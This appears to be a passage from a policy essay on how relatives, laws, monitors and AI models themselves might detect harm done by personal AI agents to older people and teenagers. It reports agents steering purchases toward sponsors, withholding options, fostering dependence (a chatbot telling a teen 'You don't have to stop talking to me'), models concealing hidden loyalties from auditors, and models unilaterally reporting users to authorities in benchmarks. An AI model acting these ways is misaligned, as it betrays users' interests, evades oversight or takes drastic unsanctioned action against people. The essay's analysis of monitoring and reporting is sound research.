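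The doctor should therefore usually tell her what help exists, offer to call with her and respect a refusal where the law allows it. Overriding her is itself a harm, which the figures don't count. There are exceptions, for example if children in the house are in danger or her husband is dictating her answers.

A woman with advanced dementia may be unable to make that choice. She cannot leave or call for help later, so if her doctor doesn't report, she may remain with the abuser indefinitely. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that her son is hurting her, and the other values are as in the third row. The expected benefit of a report is 1.4 and the expected harm of a needless investigation is 0.6, so the doctor should report.

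That changes if investigators in her area are too quick to move people into nursing homes. If this risk raises *c* from 1 to 3, the expected harm becomes 1.8 and the threshold rises from 22 to 46 percent. So although her inability to decide is a reason for someone else to act, they should still take her wishes into account. Many people with dementia who can no longer manage a bank account can still say clearly that they want to stay at home. If an agency can arrange a daily nurse or have the bank hold suspicious payments, it can often protect them there, which makes it reasonable to report on weaker suspicion.

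## Asking the people around a beneficiary to watch an AI agent

A woman whose memory is failing can now let software do her shopping and answer her messages. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can send email, fill out forms and negotiate, according to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). More than ten million people in the United States and Canada set it up in the first six weeks. A quarter of them use it daily, most commonly for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026).

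OpenAI sells similar agents called dots, which it opened to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can also sign in to websites, and that American subscribers can pay for things inside ChatGPT after approving each purchase. Approval protects a user who understands what she is approving, but it does little to protect one who has dementia and says yes to whatever appears on the screen.

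Older Americans use Muse for company as well as everyday tasks, Chow reports in *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* (2026). Meta offers Muse only to adults, so children mostly encounter AI through chatbots. Two-thirds of Americans aged 9 to 17 have used one, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Some of these are companion chatbots, designed for an ongoing relationship with the user, but a lonely teenager can use an ordinary chatbot in much the same way.

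### How an agent could mistreat someone

The most obvious form of mistreatment is steering purchases. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Osmonbekov notes that the company could gain influence over which sellers people find. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. The sales fee still gives Meta an incentive to steer purchases, though there is no evidence that Muse favours sellers who pay more.

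An agent can also withhold options. It might never mention a cheaper insurance policy, or it might ask questions that rule the policy out. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines the second method in simulated shopping. If only the sponsored shop delivers on Sundays, an agent can steer a shopper there without lying by asking, "Would you like it by Sunday?"

Other harms concern the person's relationships. An agent could foster dependence, so that a boy consults it before every small decision, or discourage contact with others, perhaps by telling him his parents wouldn't understand. In one test, a person posing as a teenager told ChatGPT that her friends thought she talked to it too much. It replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives this as an example of encouraging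 dependence.

Some failures are plain mistakes. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let the AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a sale, gave the buyer his home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived late at night. For another item, it suggested that he would accept $100 less than his minimum. Grantham-Philips (2026) explains in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Robb had granted "always allow" permissions without realising how far they went.

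Nothing suggests that Muse was serving anyone else's interest, but a seller who loses $100 is harmed either way. An agent can also fail its user by being too obliging to the strangers it deals with. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) calls this the "multi-party loyalty problem" and argues that researchers have neglected it, because most work on agents assumes that the user is the only person involved. A relative who sees the low price cannot tell whether the agent was disloyal, too eager to please the buyer or mistaken.

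### What the people nearby would see

A teacher spends hours a day with a child and may see a bruise, but nobody sits beside an agent while it works. Muse and dots run on their companies' computers, so a beneficiary's daughter sees the parcel and perhaps a bank statement, but not the sellers the agent passed over. Robb found out what had happened because a stranger turned up at his house, but most bad purchases end with an ordinary delivery.

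The agent may also hide the signs that relatives already rely on. A worried daughter often judges how her mother is doing by the tone of her mother's messages. If an agent writes those messages, they may stay cheerful and punctual even after the mother stops eating properly.

Many people could not watch an agent effectively even if they saw everything it wrote. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. When the search engine placed those books near the top, 22.4 percent of readers chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when the chatbot tried to persuade them to.

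| Version of the experiment | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books each reader named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across readers, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most of the failure came from readers not noticing bias at all. Only 22.3 percent of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any, but they were usually right about which books it had promoted. These readers had taken part in the conversation, so a daughter who sees only the parcel would presumably do worse.

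Persuaded readers were also about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Telling them about the sponsorship reduced the share who kept it by only about 5 percentage points. An observer who relies on the victim looking unhappy could therefore take a long time to notice a problem. But the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest, so the experiment cannot show how people would feel about an overpriced insurance policy.

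A single steered purchase is hard to recognise even in principle. About 22 of every 100 readers chose a sponsored book with the search engine, compared with 61 of every 100 with the persuasive chatbot, so over a third of those 61 would probably have chosen one anyway. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that an answer can be accurate and balanced and still steer someone. To show that an answer steered someone, an investigator has to estimate what that person would have done otherwise.

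A longer record makes it much easier to tell a biased agent from a fair one. Suppose one in five suitable products is sponsored and an agent makes ten purchases. A fair agent would choose five or more sponsored products about 3 percent of the time, while an agent that chose them as often as the persuaded readers did would do so about 85 percent of the time. A daughter could apply this test if the receipts showed which sellers had paid. But if ten million families with fair agents applied it, about 330,000 would raise a false alarm.

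Doctors can learn which fractures suggest that someone has hurt a baby, but people watching an AI agent have no agreed signs of disloyalty to look for. Nobody has tested the signs suggested below, and each has an innocent explanation.

| What the agent does | What someone nearby might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steers purchases | The same seller keeps appearing, at prices higher than elsewhere | She likes that seller |
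| Withholds options | She has never heard of the cheap tariff her neighbours use | She does not qualify for it |
| Fosters dependence | A boy will not choose a film without asking the chatbot | He is anxious after changing schools |
| Discourages contact | She turns down visits she used to enjoy | Her dementia is getting worse |

### From a suspicion to a report

As an illustration, suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases for a woman with dementia over several years and steers 100 of them. Her daughter visits at weekends and sees about three purchases in ten.

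| Stage | Steered purchases | Ordinary purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes them | 100 | 900 |
| The daughter sees them | 30 | 270 |
| They look odd to her | 6 | 14 |
| She questions them | 3 | 7 |
| An investigator examines them | 0 | 0 |

She questions 3 percent of the steered purchases, and seven of her ten questions are about fair purchases. The assumption that a fifth of the steered purchases she sees look odd is fairly generous, since it is close to the share of persuaded readers who noticed any bias. If she could see every purchase and nothing else changed, she would question ten steered ones and about 23 ordinary ones.

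The last row is zero because no agency is responsible for receiving such questions. Adult protective services look for a person who has harmed or neglected someone, and their investigators have no obvious way to find out why software chose one kettle over another. The daughter could complain to the company or to a consumer protection office. She would more likely ask her mother, who doesn't remember, or the agent, which can easily produce a plausible reason.

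Often the person best placed to notice a problem is also the one who installed the agent. About one American adult in four cares for a loved one, and many are turning to AI for help, according to Hughes Spruill (2026), in *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs*. Most will have good motives, but a nephew could set up his aunt's agent to approve payments to him automatically, and a care home could give residents a companion that soothes them whenever they mention complaining. A school that bought a tutoring chatbot to save money has some reason not to examine closely what it tells pupils. These agents might serve the installer while failing the beneficiary, and the bank or a visiting nurse would have to notice, as with the son who employs his mother's aide.

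### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT's parental alerts are one of the few systems in use that notify an outsider when something is wrong. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to receive notices "in limited high-risk situations". In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and added notices about eating disorders.

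The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American charity Common Sense Media, tested the alerts that autumn. Its testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. None of these accounts triggered an alert, even after conversations lasting up to an hour. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Fowler, who works with the institute, counted four alerts across all its testing.

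Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. After the tests, the company disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. This delay might explain many of the failures, but Fowler says some came well after that period.

Two alerts in 450 prompts do not amount to a detection rate of 0.4 percent, because a parent needs one alert about a child in danger, not one per message. The new accounts are better evidence, because each represents something like one child. If the alerts worked half the time, the chance of getting no alert on any of twelve such accounts would be about one in 4,000, provided all of them had been linked for long enough and the failures were independent. But the testers were not real teenagers, and OpenAI's system may have treated them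 differently for reasons nobody outside the company can check. The institute also takes money from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, though it says it controls its own findings.

A company may have good reasons to wait for a pattern before it alerts a parent. Otherwise, a single dark joke could alarm a parent, and a girl whose father hits her could be in more danger if he learned what she had written. Teenagers who expect an alert may also stop confiding in the chatbot, much as some avoid therapists who have to report. But when a child first mentions a plan to end her life, the company cannot wait weeks for a pattern.

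The alerts also reach parents only if ChatGPT identifies their child as a child. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They talked about puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version.

Even perfect alerts would miss most mistreatment by the chatbot. Parents get an alert when their child may be in danger, but not when the chatbot is making the child dependent on it. The company decides what triggers an alert, and alerting parents to mistreatment would mean admitting its own failure. A parent who receives no alerts may assume the child is fine, which is probably worse than knowing that no alerts exist.

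### What the state chatbot laws require

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI system. They also require a procedure for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring that user to crisis services.

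Ten of the laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors. They generally require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. Tobey and colleagues give the example of discouraging a user from seeking help from adults. As written, this requirement covers two of the four harms quite well. The laws also generally require tools that let parents manage privacy settings and screen time.

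All of these duties fall on the company. Tobey and colleagues describe none that would require a parent, teacher or carer to report a chatbot that was isolating a child. The crisis procedures mostly refer the user to sources of help, so the child still has to act. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation when someone shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

These laws protect an older woman much less than her grandson, because the protections against dependency cover only minors. She must be told that the AI companion is not human, though she may forget this within hours, and the crisis procedure also applies to her.

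It is unclear whether the laws cover shopping agents. Most cover only chatbots that have humanlike features and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Five states have broader laws that cover anything that "simulates human conversation and interaction", and eleven of the laws exempt chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions. Muse chats with its user for weeks and also books her train, so lawyers could argue either way. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are pressing states to exempt some of their main products.

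More laws may follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. It sorts their provisions into nineteen types, including independent audits, parental tools and limits on advertising, but has no category for reports from the people around the user.

### Incident reports from developers

Other laws require AI developers to report incidents. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. These incidents are severe, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than a billion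 dollars of damage in a single incident. An agent that cost a million older people $200 each would do $200 million of damage, well below that threshold.

California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. The daughter could report a catastrophe caused by her mother's agent this way, but not an ordinary mistake such as buying the wrong kettle.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An organisation that uses such a system must tell the supplier about these incidents. This second requirement comes close to a duty on an observer, since it could apply to a hospital, but an ordinary shopping agent would not usually count as high-risk.

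Another part of the Act fits the daughter's case better. It bans AI systems that exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and anyone who suspects a breach may complain to a national authority. She could report an agent that exploited her mother's dementia, but she would need some evidence of how it had done so, and slightly overpriced groceries might not amount to significant harm, even over many orders.

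### How hospitals report faulty devices

American hospitals and nursing homes already have to report harm from machines they did not build. If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, they must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, within ten working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device. Staff need only information that reasonably suggests the device was involved, so they do not have to work out what went wrong before reporting.

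Congress created this duty in 1990, after its investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, found in 1986 that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. More serious problems were even less likely to reach it.

The duty to report did not solve the problem. In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals, after reports that contaminated scopes had spread infections and that a surgical tool had spread cancer inside patients. Some of the hospitals had not filed the required reports on deaths or serious injuries, and staff often did not know the rules. The FDA had chosen hospitals where it already suspected trouble, so their record may be worse than average, but it concluded from the small number of reports from other hospitals that these were not unusual.

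Harm is much easier to detect and report in a hospital than at home. A patient's death is hard to miss, trained staff are in the building, and an engineer can keep a broken pump and test it. When an AI agent makes a bad purchase, there is no faulty device to test, and the company may have changed the software by the time anyone asks. If hospitals often fail to report deaths, relatives probably won't report many steered purchases.

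### What a workable duty would need

No law yet requires the people around a beneficiary to report a disloyal agent. Anyone proposing such a duty would first have to define the event that triggers it. "The agent was disloyal" is too vague for a care assistant, who cannot see why the agent acted as it did. *Loyal Agents* (2026) includes a written standard that could be a starting point. It requires an agent to follow the user's stated goals, give no weight to other parties' interests, and never choose an option that breaks the user's stated requirements.

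The rule about stated requirements would be the easiest to turn into a duty to report. If a woman tells her agent to spend nothing over $100 without asking Anna, and it spends $300 without asking, Anna doesn't have to work out why. Like the five situations in the English Act, such a narrow trigger would spare people a lot of guesswork but miss a great deal. For example, an agent could steer every purchase towards one seller without breaking the $100 limit.

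Observers would also need readable records of what the agent bought, which alternatives it considered, whether a seller paid a fee, what it sent in the user's name and who last changed its settings. A full record would seriously intrude on the user's privacy. It would show a daughter her mother's letters and medical appointments, and it would be very useful to a nephew who wanted to rob the mother. A record of only purchases and settings would reveal less. The user could choose who sees it while she is still able to, and an outsider such as her bank could hold a second copy.

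Whoever receives the report must be able to investigate it. Salvi and colleagues note that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs, so the recipient would need legal power to obtain them. It could then give the same agent the same request many times with the seller's fee removed and see whether the choices changed. The daughter cannot make that comparison, which would also help distinguish a disloyal agent from one that a website had fooled. *Generative AI Advertising* describes an earlier study in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those endorsed by the platform, so a shop might steer an agent without its developer's help.

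Reporters need protection too. A care assistant who reports the care home's own companion system risks her job as much as one who reports a colleague, and a mother may fear that the company will close her account. Federal law keeps hospitals' device reports out of most private lawsuits unless the reporter knew they were false, and a new reporting duty could come with the same protection. Reports should also go through a channel the agent cannot read, which rules out the inbox it manages.

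A duty to report problems with an AI agent would make more sense for care homes, schools and paid professionals than for relatives. Institutions can train staff and keep records, and a daughter who misses an odd purchase hardly deserves a penalty. But the institution may have chosen the agent, so the duty would also need to cover someone outside it.

### Whether people would still see too little

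Suppose all of this existed, and the daughter in the example could read every purchase. Suppose also that training doubled the share of steered purchases that looked odd to her, without making her more suspicious of ordinary ones, and that she reported everything odd. She would report 40 of the 100 steered purchases and about 47 of the 900 ordinary ones. That is much better than three questions that went nowhere, but it still misses 60 steered purchases. It also requires a daughter with time to read 1,000 receipts and an agency willing to receive 87 reports about one woman's shopping.

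A good reply to this objection is that millions of people use the same agent, so a fault that one family uncovers could be corrected for everyone. A social worker, by contrast, has to find each abused child separately. Suppose 100,000 households each have one steered purchase and only one household in a thousand reports it. A single office collecting these reports would have 100 of them, many perhaps naming the same seller. No such office exists, but it could put the reports together fairly easily, which nobody did with the fragments in Kilkenny.

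Pooling reports works best when the steering is crude and the same for everyone. An agent that favoured a different seller for each user, by a few dollars at a time, would not produce a cluster of complaints. Pooling also doesn't help detect a nephew's private settings, because they affect only one household. If relatives notice only what is unusual, they will never report an agent that has steered purchases from the start, because its choices look normal to them.

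Some harm can be prevented without an observer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that had a reason to recommend sponsored products. Adding a request of about twenty words from the user removed this bias in all twelve, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A daughter could perhaps add such a request to her mother's standing instructions in a minute, and it might achieve more than months of reading receipts. The request would do little against a payday loan or a fake remedy, and a developer could train later models to ignore it.

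People are probably better at noticing dependence and isolation than at noticing purchases an AI agent has steered, because dependence and isolation show in daily life. A teacher can see that a boy has stopped sitting with his friends, and an aide can notice that a woman's phone no longer rings on Sundays. Neither can tell from this whether the agent caused the change or only filled a gap, but the teacher can still ask the boy how he is, and the aide can still call the woman's sister.

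## Using other automated systems as observers of an AI agent

A daughter who visits at weekends has no time to read a thousand receipts, but software could read them in minutes. Automated systems already monitor people on a very large scale, checking photographs for child abuse, school essays for signs of suicide risk and chatbot conversations for threats. Their record is a useful guide to how a system that watched an AI agent might perform.

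### Images of child abuse

Federal law makes American online platforms something like mandated reporters. A company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit whose CyberTipline passes reports to the police. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes.

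The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public made about 170,000 of them, including about 5,700 from victims themselves, or one in every 3,700 reports. Companies made the other 99 percent, and much of their searching is automatic. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and detected more than 97 percent of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express's *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

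Offenders share the same pictures for years, so these figures are not counts of children. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. The repetition makes the images easier for software to detect. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before they add its "hash", a code computed from the file, to a list they share with companies. A match is therefore strong evidence, because people have already judged the picture. But the list doesn't help platforms detect new photographs.

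Many of the reports are of little use. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives the police enough to work with, and "informational" if it contains too little or concerns an image that many people have already reported. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, so roughly a fifth were informational. The two counts add up to more than the total, so NCMEC presumably counted some reports twice. For more than 10 percent of companies' reports, NCMEC couldn't work out where the offence had happened, so it had no local police force to send them to. Amazon's AI division alone sent 1.1 million reports about suspected images in AI training data, and none contained information anyone could act on. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

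These figures don't measure how often reports are false alarms, because a report of a real rape can lack a location and a father's photograph of his baby in the bath can be reported with full user details.

The law helps to explain why so many reports contain so little information. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf that platforms must report an apparent offence once they have "actual knowledge" of it, but don't have to look for abuse or send timely or substantial information. A company can therefore comply by sending almost nothing, and will have little to report if it doesn't look for abuse.

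Companies do report more when the law requires it. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when reporting it was voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025, after it became mandatory. The increase is good evidence that companies obey the law, though Shehan treats it as proof of the law's power. We can't tell from the number of reports how many more children the police found.

Automated observers also need legal permission to look. In the European Union, the temporary rule that let platforms scan for abuse images expired on 3 April 2026. During an earlier gap that began in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse itself is very unlikely to have fallen nearly as much.

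### Pupils' writing

School monitoring software has more trouble with false alarms. Programs such as Gaggle scan what pupils write and store in their school accounts, and alert staff to possible self-harm or violence. A 2025 Associated Press investigation found that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework.

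That leaves about 400 alerts that officials took seriously, a precision of roughly one in three. Comparing this with the one in five for teachers' reports is biased in the software's favour, because a school official who decides that an essay is worrying applies a much looser test than an investigator does. The 1,200 alerts also provide no information about pupils the software missed, such as a girl who writes about suicide on her own phone.

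A true alert can still lead to a harmful response. The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of the hospitalised children may have been in great danger, but others may have needed only a talk with a counsellor.

### When an AI company calls the police

AI companies largely decide for themselves when to tell the police about a user who threatens violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a smaller group of serious cases gets a fuller investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

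One case has shaped the debate about that threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in British Columbia who had described gun violence over several days. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. The company closed the account instead. In February 2026, according to the police, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

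The software and some of the people who read the messages had detected the danger, but the case stopped at the decision whether to report it, as the Alabama nurses' cases had. Closing the account may have made matters worse by leaving the company with less to monitor. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told the Canadian government in a letter that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which the company found only after her name became public.

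O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and that it would refer the same account today. This is reassuring about one case, but it leaves out how many other users wrote similar things in 2025 and hurt nobody, which OpenAI would need to know to measure how the looser threshold affects precision. The change is also voluntary, and OpenAI can reverse it at any time. The Next Web (2026) noted in April that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report such threats.

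OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compares with earlier quarters. So people outside the company cannot estimate what share of the referrals were useful or how many were false alarms. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those figures.

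The company files far more reports of child exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. Possessing a child abuse image is itself a crime, so a reviewer usually needs only to look at the image, whereas a sentence about killing someone may be a plan, a joke or a line from a novel.

Two referrals that led to arrests show that the outcome depends heavily on what the police find afterwards. In Florida, a 25-year-old man described to ChatGPT how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. The FBI passed on his messages, and officers visited the woman, who had kept many screenshots of his harassment. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story. In Brazil, police accused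 a farmer of discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

The Brazilian case is close to the kind that reporting laws are meant for, since an eight-year-old boy could hardly have known about the conversations. But in both cases the police reportedly received only what the man had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, an investigator cannot tell whether the chatbot calmed the user, ignored him or encouraged him. The company chooses what to send, and it has an obvious interest in whether those replies are disclosed.

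Anthropic has also reported users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks. In the first, a man told the company's chatbot, Claude, on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle, and he named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. In the second, deputies in Florida arrested a woman who had written that she would attack the sheriff's office. She told them she used Claude as a diary.

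Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold. He does not argue that the company should have stayed silent, which would be hard to defend. Teachers in England, by contrast, will be able to read the five situations in which they must report.

### Models that report on their own

In all of these cases, a person read the messages before anyone called the police. An AI agent with an email account could make a report without that review. For example, an agent that pays an older woman's bills may be the first to detect that her nephew is emptying her savings, and it could write to her bank or the police without asking anyone.

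Several tests measure how readily models do this. The best known is SnitchBench, by the software developer Theo Browne. It grew out of tests that Anthropic described when it released its Claude 4 models in 2025, according to Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*. The model receives an email tool and files about a company committing a serious crime, such as a drug maker hiding patients' deaths. Nobody asks it to report anything.

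In SnitchBench, a second model then reads the record of each run and looks for the first attempt to contact a government agency or the media. Only contact with outsiders counts as a report. When Willison, another developer, repeated the test, OpenAI's o4-mini raised its concerns only inside the company. This did not count as a report, though many employers would want concerns raised that way.

Martelletti reports in *What Happens When Your AI Assistant Starts Snitching?* that Claude Opus 4 contacted the authorities in 90 percent of runs and Grok 4 in all of them. Grok 4 also contacted the media in 80 percent of runs. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a user's post on a product website, and the post describes the instructions as "neutral" but also mentions telling the model to act in the interest of public welfare. Newer models have replaced both of these 2025 models,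 so the rates may not apply to anything people use today.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* tests the same behaviour over a wider range of staged misconduct. The paper defines whistleblowing as disclosing suspected misconduct to someone outside the conversation without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families. Models whistleblew less often when they had a more complex task to finish, and substantially more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally.

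This sensitivity to instructions is a serious problem for anyone relying on models as observers. A care home that sets up a companion system for its residents also writes the system's instructions, and could make reports rarer just by giving it more to do. A malicious relative could instead urge an agent to act boldly against a carer he wants to get rid of.

The tests are also limited because a model that reports everybody scores 100 percent if every scenario contains real misconduct. SnitchBench therefore measures willingness to report more than skill at identifying misconduct, and a model with a high score could still make many false accusations. A better test would include innocent companies whose files look suspicious.

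### Whether a model should accuse anyone

Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have told their models not to report misconduct to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct in this way could in principle be right once other options have failed. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule it out, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for its models, also excludes whistleblowing as a way of enforcing law or morality.

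A good argument on the other side is that an agent reading someone's bank statements every day may be the only outsider who sees a theft, and unlike a care worker, it has no job or friends to lose by speaking up. If it says nothing because its developer told it not to get involved, that is the kind of silence reporting laws are meant to prevent.

An agent usually sees less than a teacher does. It may find ten transfers to a nephew but no record that he pays for his aunt's groceries in cash. A teacher can ask the child a question, look at her face and wait a day. An agent may have only the files, which may have come from someone who wants to deceive it. Its mistakes would also spread further, because a model with poor judgement makes the same mistake in every household that uses it, while a teacher's poor judgement affects one school.

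Some of these objections apply more to hasty reports than to reports in general. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a proposal for how models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that notices a suspicious change to some software tests. In the desired version, it looks up who approved the change, finds a record explaining why the old tests were unreliable, confirms that better ones have replaced them, and files no report. In the undesired version, it immediately reports the change through an internal channel. An agent that found the ten transfers could similarly look for receipts or ask the aunt, although asking the nephew might warn him if he is stealing.

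Models do not yet seem consistent enough for even this limited role. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of four kinds of failure in leading models working as agents, including helping with fraud and coaching whistleblowers. A scheme that gave models the power to accuse people would have to deal with both tendencies, since the first leads to silence about real crimes and the second to pressure on people to report.

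A sensible compromise is to let the agent stop and tell a person. It could refuse the eleventh transfer and show the aunt, or a contact she chose earlier, why it refused. Brokers who suspect exploitation can already do much the same. This compromise also leaves the accusation to someone who can find out about the groceries.

### One system watching another

The software discussed so far watches people, but an observer of a disloyal agent has to watch the agent itself. Companies already do some of this. OpenAI runs "a separate check before dots act" (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026), and users can add their own rules. A check before each action could stop a purchase that exceeds a woman's $100 limit. It would have a harder time catching an agent that chose a $45 kettle because it was sponsored, since only the reason for the purchase is wrong.

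A monitor can't rely on asking an agent whether it is loyal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties, that the models do not reveal when asked. They also built an AI agent to audit such models, and used it to study which auditing tools work best.

A regulator could test an automated monitor by planting a thousand deliberately disloyal sessions among those it reviews and counting how many it catches, then doing the same with fair sessions and counting the false alarms. Child protection has never been able to test teachers this way, because nobody can secretly place abused children in a school to see how many the teachers notice. The test would still overstate the monitor's accuracy if real disloyalty is subtler than the planted kind.

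### Ten million sessions

A very accurate monitor can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose it reads 10 million sessions in which an agent acts for its user, and the agent is disloyal in one session in 10,000. If the monitor catches 90 percent of the disloyal sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it will produce 900 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

The monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 disloyal sessions and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,000 fair ones. Only one alert in twelve is therefore correct, a much lower share than in the Kansas schools, although few human observers could match this monitor's accuracy. To make half the alerts correct, its developers would have to cut wrong flags from one in 1,000 fair sessions to about one in 11,000.

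Investigating all 10,900 alerts at twenty minutes each would take about 3,600 hours, or two people's work for a year. But about 2.5 million people use Muse every day, so at one session each per day, they would reach 10 million sessions in four days. Checking every alert would then take around 190 full-time reviewers, which a large technology company could easily afford but a state consumer office could not.

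The total number of alerts is informative even if most of them are false. If the agent were always loyal, the monitor would raise about 10,000 alerts, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than about 200. A total of 10,900 is therefore a strong sign that something is wrong, but only if the regulator knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate were 0.109 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the monitor would raise about 10,900 alerts even for a loyal agent.

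### Pooling purchases

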